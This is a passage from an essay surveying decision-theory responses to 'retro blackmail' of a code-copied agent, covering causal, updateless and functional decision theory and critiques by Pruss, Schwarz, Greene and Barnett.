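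Carlsmith rejects the simulation defense altogether. A predictor might work without simulations, like the researcher who only reads code, by using genes or observations of many similar people. Carlsmith doubts that one-boxing is right only when a simulation is involved. He also objects that the defense fails for selfish agents. A simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing when the real agent keeps its money, so only the real agent's reasons for declining remain. This objection is weaker for a stock-trading program, which could easily aim to increase the balance of a particular account wherever the program is running. Carlsmith grants that CDT may recommend one-boxing to agents with such unselfish goals when the predictor uses simulations.

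His other objections concern CDT more broadly. The defense doesn't help selfish twins in a prisoner's dilemma, where he thinks defecting is plainly wrong, and his attraction to one-boxing doesn't come from uncertainty about being a simulation. Neither objection shows that a CDT agent would fail to escape a retro-blackmailer who really does run simulations. But this escape depends on the blackmailer's method of prediction, so it offers little protection, especially if the blackmailer can choose a method that doesn't involve simulating the agent.

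### Pruss's reading and his remedy

In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) instead locates the problem in keeping to a policy of never paying. In his retelling, John blackmails Patrick, whose behavior he judges well. Patrick would do well to adopt the policy, but once the blackmail arrives, he would benefit from dropping it, and John can foresee this. Pruss takes this to be basically the story of retro blackmail.

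Patrick's problem is real, but it differs from the one Soares and Fallenstein raise. They allow the agent to bind itself so that it would definitely refuse, and they object that it sees no reason to. Making the patch impossible to remove would solve Patrick's problem, but it wouldn't change any entry in the loss table.

Pruss suggests giving agents the power to lower their own utility for chosen outcomes, but never to raise it. In his view, breaking a commitment makes the agent worse off, but keeping it earns no bonus. If it did, people would have a reason to promise things they would do anyway, such as eating breakfast. Patrick could promise never to give in to blackmailers like John, or build a robot that zaps him painfully if he does. With the sums from retro blackmail, the penalty would have to be worth more than $50 million, because once the virus is out, paying is better than refusing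 by that amount.

When the demand comes, Patrick would like to undo this penalty by raising the utility of paying again, but he can't. He could make himself pay by lowering the utility of refusing below that of paying, but then he would end up worse off than if he refused. Heath White, commenting on the post, noted that the basic logic goes back to Schelling in the 1960s, and that guilt and other people's disapproval already serve as penalties for breaking commitments.

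The remedy works for the problem Pruss describes, but not for retro blackmail. The agent in retro blackmail would have to decide at step 2 whether to impose the penalty on itself, and its copy would face the same decision. If the copy doesn't impose one, the researcher releases the virus. An agent with a penalty then refuses to pay and loses $150 million, while an agent without one pays $100 million. CDT therefore rejects the penalty for the same reason it rejects the patch. Patrick's robot protects him because John judges him as he is now, with the robot. If John relied only on what he had learned about Patrick as a child, the robot wouldn't deter him, and Patrick, reasoning causally, wouldn't build it.

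## The updateless and functional answers, and their critics

A CDT agent rejects the patch, or any penalty with the same effect, because it treats its copy's choice as settled. Soares and Fallenstein think the problem is how the agent evaluates its options. They look for a fix in updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. A UDT agent chooses policies instead of acts and compares them using logical counterfactuals instead of causal ones.

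### Choosing policies

Choosing policies doesn't require a new kind of counterfactual, so CDT can have an updateless version. In counterfactual blackmail, this version refuses because it follows the policy CDT would have picked before the researcher took the code.

In retro blackmail the agent pays, because any rule it adopts during its life comes too late to change the original code. As long as the agent holds its copy's policy fixed, a policy of refusing looks more expensive than one of paying, just as the patch did.

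### Logical counterfactuals

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn independently arrived at the other idea behind UDT, the logical counterfactual. This is an imagined world in which a decision algorithm gives a different output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. When an agent in retro blackmail imagines refusing, it must also imagine its copy refusing. It therefore compares losing nothing with losing $100 million, and refuses.

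Soares and Fallenstein try to make this precise by extending Pearl's graphs. They add a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on its output. But nobody knows how to draw such a graph in general. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also have to work out what happens to programs that only resemble it, such as an opponent that copies its move 80% of the time.

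### Running proof-based UDT on retro blackmail

Their other attempt, proof-based UDT, does without the graph. It treats the world as a program E() that computes an outcome, and the agent as a program A() that computes a policy. It then looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The procedure starts with the best outcome and goes through the policies one by one, asking each time whether there is a proof of

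A() = *policy* → E() = *outcome*.

If no policy passes, it moves on to the next best outcome. It returns the first policy that passes, or the first policy on the list if none ever does.

Soares and Fallenstein apply this to a simplified version of retro blackmail, in which the agent can't rewrite itself after the researcher takes the code. The possible policies are Pay and Refuse. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if there is no blackmail, −100 if the agent pays, and −150 if the agent refuses and the virus activates.

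1. The procedure looks for a proof that Pay leads to 0. If A() returns Pay, the researcher's copy of A() returns it too, so the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million. There is no such proof.
2. It looks for a proof that Refuse leads to 0. If A() returns Refuse, so does the researcher's copy, and the researcher holds the virus back. This proof exists, so the procedure returns Refuse.

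It never reaches −100 or −150. No one has to tell it where the copy is, because the researcher's forecast is part of E() and any proof about E() must account for it.

The result depends on the researcher's copy running the same program as the agent. Suppose engineers install UDT in a machine that started out with CDT, and a researcher who has only the old code doesn't foresee the change. The virus then comes whatever the new program returns. The procedure finds no proof that any action leads to 0, moves on to −100, finds a proof that Pay leads to it, and returns Pay. To protect a machine from retro-blackmailers, its designers would have to build UDT in from the start.

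### Where the procedure breaks down

Checking whether a proof exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever finish running. Soares and Fallenstein don't mind this, since they intend the procedure to define the best policy, not to be run. They are more concerned that the procedure needs a proof of a definite outcome, which may not exist when chance plays a part or when other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

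Spurious proofs are another problem. Suppose someone uses the procedure to find the best policy for a very simple agent that always refuses. Peano Arithmetic proves that this agent doesn't pay. In classical logic a false statement implies anything, so there is also a proof that if the agent pays, it loses nothing. Pay comes first on the list, so the procedure returns Pay as the best policy.

This can't happen when the procedure evaluates itself. A proof that it doesn't return Pay would make it return Pay, so if arithmetic is consistent there is no such proof. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a trick that leaves the underlying question open. They doubt that logical implication is the right way to define what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do.

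They also describe a game in which a UDT agent does badly against a weaker reasoner. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. This is awkward for a theory meant to resist blackmail, since the human's 9 works much like a threat.

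A LessWrong participant objected that an updateless agent would do better to write 5 every time, so that people would learn not to try 9. Soares agreed that an ideal theory should reason this way. But proof-based UDT, as defined, doesn't do so. He said the hard part is turning the philosophy into mathematics.

### Committing before the universe began

The same participant proposed a simpler rule, which is to do whatever a CDT agent would have wanted to bind itself to do before the universe began, if it could have done so without giving anything up. That commitment would precede the original code and could affect the forecast, so an agent following the rule refuses to pay in retro blackmail. A CDT agent wouldn't adopt this rule, but the participant pointed out that people aren't pure CDT agents and could adopt it.

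Soares replied that the rule works only when two agents are alike because of a common cause. He imagined two alien species that build AIs soon after the universe begins, too far apart for any signal to have passed between them. The AIs spread through space, meet and play a prisoner's dilemma. They may reason alike, but no earlier commitment by one could have affected the other. The participant was content for them to defect, yet agreed that an AI should cooperate if it discovered that its opponent happened to have the same source code. This concession counts against the rule, which gives the AI no reason to cooperate in that case.

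Soares used the example, which he didn't claim was realistic, to show that an ideal theory has to consider logical effects as well as causal ones. In retro blackmail, unlike in his example, the agent and its copy have a common origin, so retro blackmail alone doesn't establish that a theory needs logical counterfactuals. It shows that the agent must choose as if its decision could affect its original code, and the participant's rule achieves that too.

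### Functional decision theory and mechanical blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) bases a theory of rational choice on logical counterfactuals. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other.

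Let V be the agent's utility, *x* what it has observed, P its beliefs and G its graph of what depends on what. The two theories then choose the act *a* that maximizes these quantities:

- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

CDT sets the physical act and takes the observation as given, while FDT sets the function's output for the input *x*, which can change whether the agent observes *x*. An FDT agent holding a blackmail letter can therefore treat the fact that refusers rarely get such letters as a reason to refuse.

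The paper's main blackmail case, mechanical blackmail, is counterfactual blackmail with different sums. The blackmailer demands $1,000, and a refusal costs her and the agent $1,000,000 each. An FDT agent who has received the letter compares losing $1,000 with never having received it, and refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs an average of $900 and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent still refuses. The break-even rate is 0.1%. They also say that the agent pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100.

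If the blackmailer always targets payers, the break-even rate is the demand divided by the damage, which is two thirds for the amounts in retro blackmail. Small demands backed by large threats are therefore much harder for an FDT agent to resist.

The paper never mentions retro blackmail. It credits Soares and Fallenstein with XOR blackmail and mechanical blackmail, and it cites their report on how a CDT agent would modify itself. FDT gives the same answer to retro blackmail as UDT, provided the agent's original code followed FDT.

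### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a situation again. FDT may tell this person to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz considers this insane because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

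Suppose that 10,000 refusers and 10,000 payers each encounter the blackmailer from the example with the 0.09% error rate. She targets about nine of the refusers by mistake, and they lose about $9 million in total. She targets all of the payers, who lose $10 million. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine would have saved $999,000 by paying. Schwarz judges the choice by the options available to those nine, while Yudkowsky and Soares judge it by the results of being a refuser.

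In the comments on Schwarz's post, one defender of FDT argued that a perfect predictor would never blackmail an FDT agent, so the case in which FDT does worse is impossible. Schwarz answered that he meant a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible. Another defender pointed out that FDT does pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. That is true, but one case in which FDT refuses is enough for Schwarz's objection, and if ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT refuses to pay even $1 when the error rate is below one in a million.

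#### Fair problems and stability

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by citing its record in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that dilemma. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, though they admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. Schwarz doubts that anyone can define it without assuming the answer. A causal theorist would call even Newcomb's problem unfair, because the result also depends on what is already in the box, and could say the same of retro blackmail, where the result also depends on the original code.

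Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT is stable. An FDT agent that has received the letter does not want to become a CDT agent and pay, because an algorithm that planned to do this would attract more blackmail. FDT differs from CDT in this respect, but stability is easy to achieve, as the alphabetical rule showed. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the claim that FDT agents get more of what they want.

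Schwarz has a counterexample to that claim. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent would. Like the original code in retro blackmail, the father's decision lies in the past but depends on the same function. A defender objected that the father's choice must have been different, since his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe that the choices were the same. He added that nobody had properly worked out what FDT recommends here.

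If the aim is to build agents that resist blackmail, Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A vengeful or proud agent refuses because it dislikes giving in more than it dislikes the damage. In retro blackmail, the pride would have to be in the original code. One defender of FDT objected that this proposal confuses goals with strategies. It also requires the programmers to foresee the kind of threat, whereas a better decision theory ought to handle unforeseen ones.

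### Judging theories by their success

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the disagreement as one about what an experiment should vary. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, taking both boxes does better in Newcomb's problem. If the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory, theories that recommend taking one box do better, because the predictor responds to the agent's theory. Greene prefers to vary the theory. He finds it odd that being rational should hold anyone back once differences in ability, beliefs and luck are removed.

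He also proposes that a problem is fair only if its rewards do not essentially refer to the theory that the agent uses. A problem that fails this test is like a drug trial in which someone poisons only the patients who get the drug. Retro blackmail passes because the researcher cares only about payment.

However, Greene says that if a prediction is made before the agent exists, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality. Retro blackmail is a borderline case, because the researcher makes the forecast during the agent's lifetime but bases it on code that the agent never had a chance to influence. A causal theorist could therefore blame the programmers for the loss. This would be a weak objection to Soares and Fallenstein, who want to know what programmers should build.

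### A causal theory of policies

In the Oxford philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett tries to get FDT's results without its impossible suppositions. If a function returns *a*, then supposing that it returns *b* is a contradiction, from which one could prove that *b* has as high a utility as one likes. This is the problem of spurious proofs again. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical" and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

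Barnett uses an ordinary causal graph with an extra node for the agent's policy. Arrows run from this node to the agent's act and, through the predictor, to the forecast. The agent evaluates an act *a* by setting the policy node to "the kind of agent that does *a* in this problem" and following the causal effects. An agent who supposes that it is a different kind of agent supposes something false, but not contradictory. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use a supposition like this.

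Barnett's theory makes different recommendations in retro blackmail depending on where the policy node goes. Barnett describes choosing to take one box as also choosing to *have been* the kind of agent that takes one box. If so, the policy comes before the agent's original code, and the agent should refuse to pay. The updateless CDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe pays because its policy comes after that code. Barnett argues that an agent that is free to choose its act in every problem is also free to choose its policy, because the policy is just the collection of those acts. But this only gives the agent control over what it does from now on, so a causal theorist can still deny that it has any control over its original code.

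The thesis also warns about acting as if one had precommitted. In one example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the buyer, with $100 off for anyone who registered the year before. The best plan was to register and then join. A buyer who can't remember registering, and thinks she did so with probability *p*, can expect to gain 100*p* − 50 dollars by joining, so she should join only if *p* is at least one half. The machine that got UDT too late is like a buyer who never registered. Refusing would have been part of the best plan, but the researcher is responding to the code the machine actually had.

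### Commitment instead of choice

A more recent proposal would settle the dispute by using decision theory to determine which choices are rational and a separate theory of commitment to determine how an agent should bind its future self. An agent would commit once, as early as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to precommit to. It would then act much like an FDT agent, without having to claim that refusing is rational once the letter has arrived or that a decision can affect the past. Schwarz could accept much of this, since he already agrees that binding oneself in advance can be rational.

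The proposal assumes that any agent has reason to make this commitment. That is plausible for people, because hardly any predictions of their earlier selves were accurate enough to matter now. But a retro-blackmailer has the agent's original code and can use it to predict the agent very well. For a CDT agent in that position, the general commitment includes the patch, which the agent declines.
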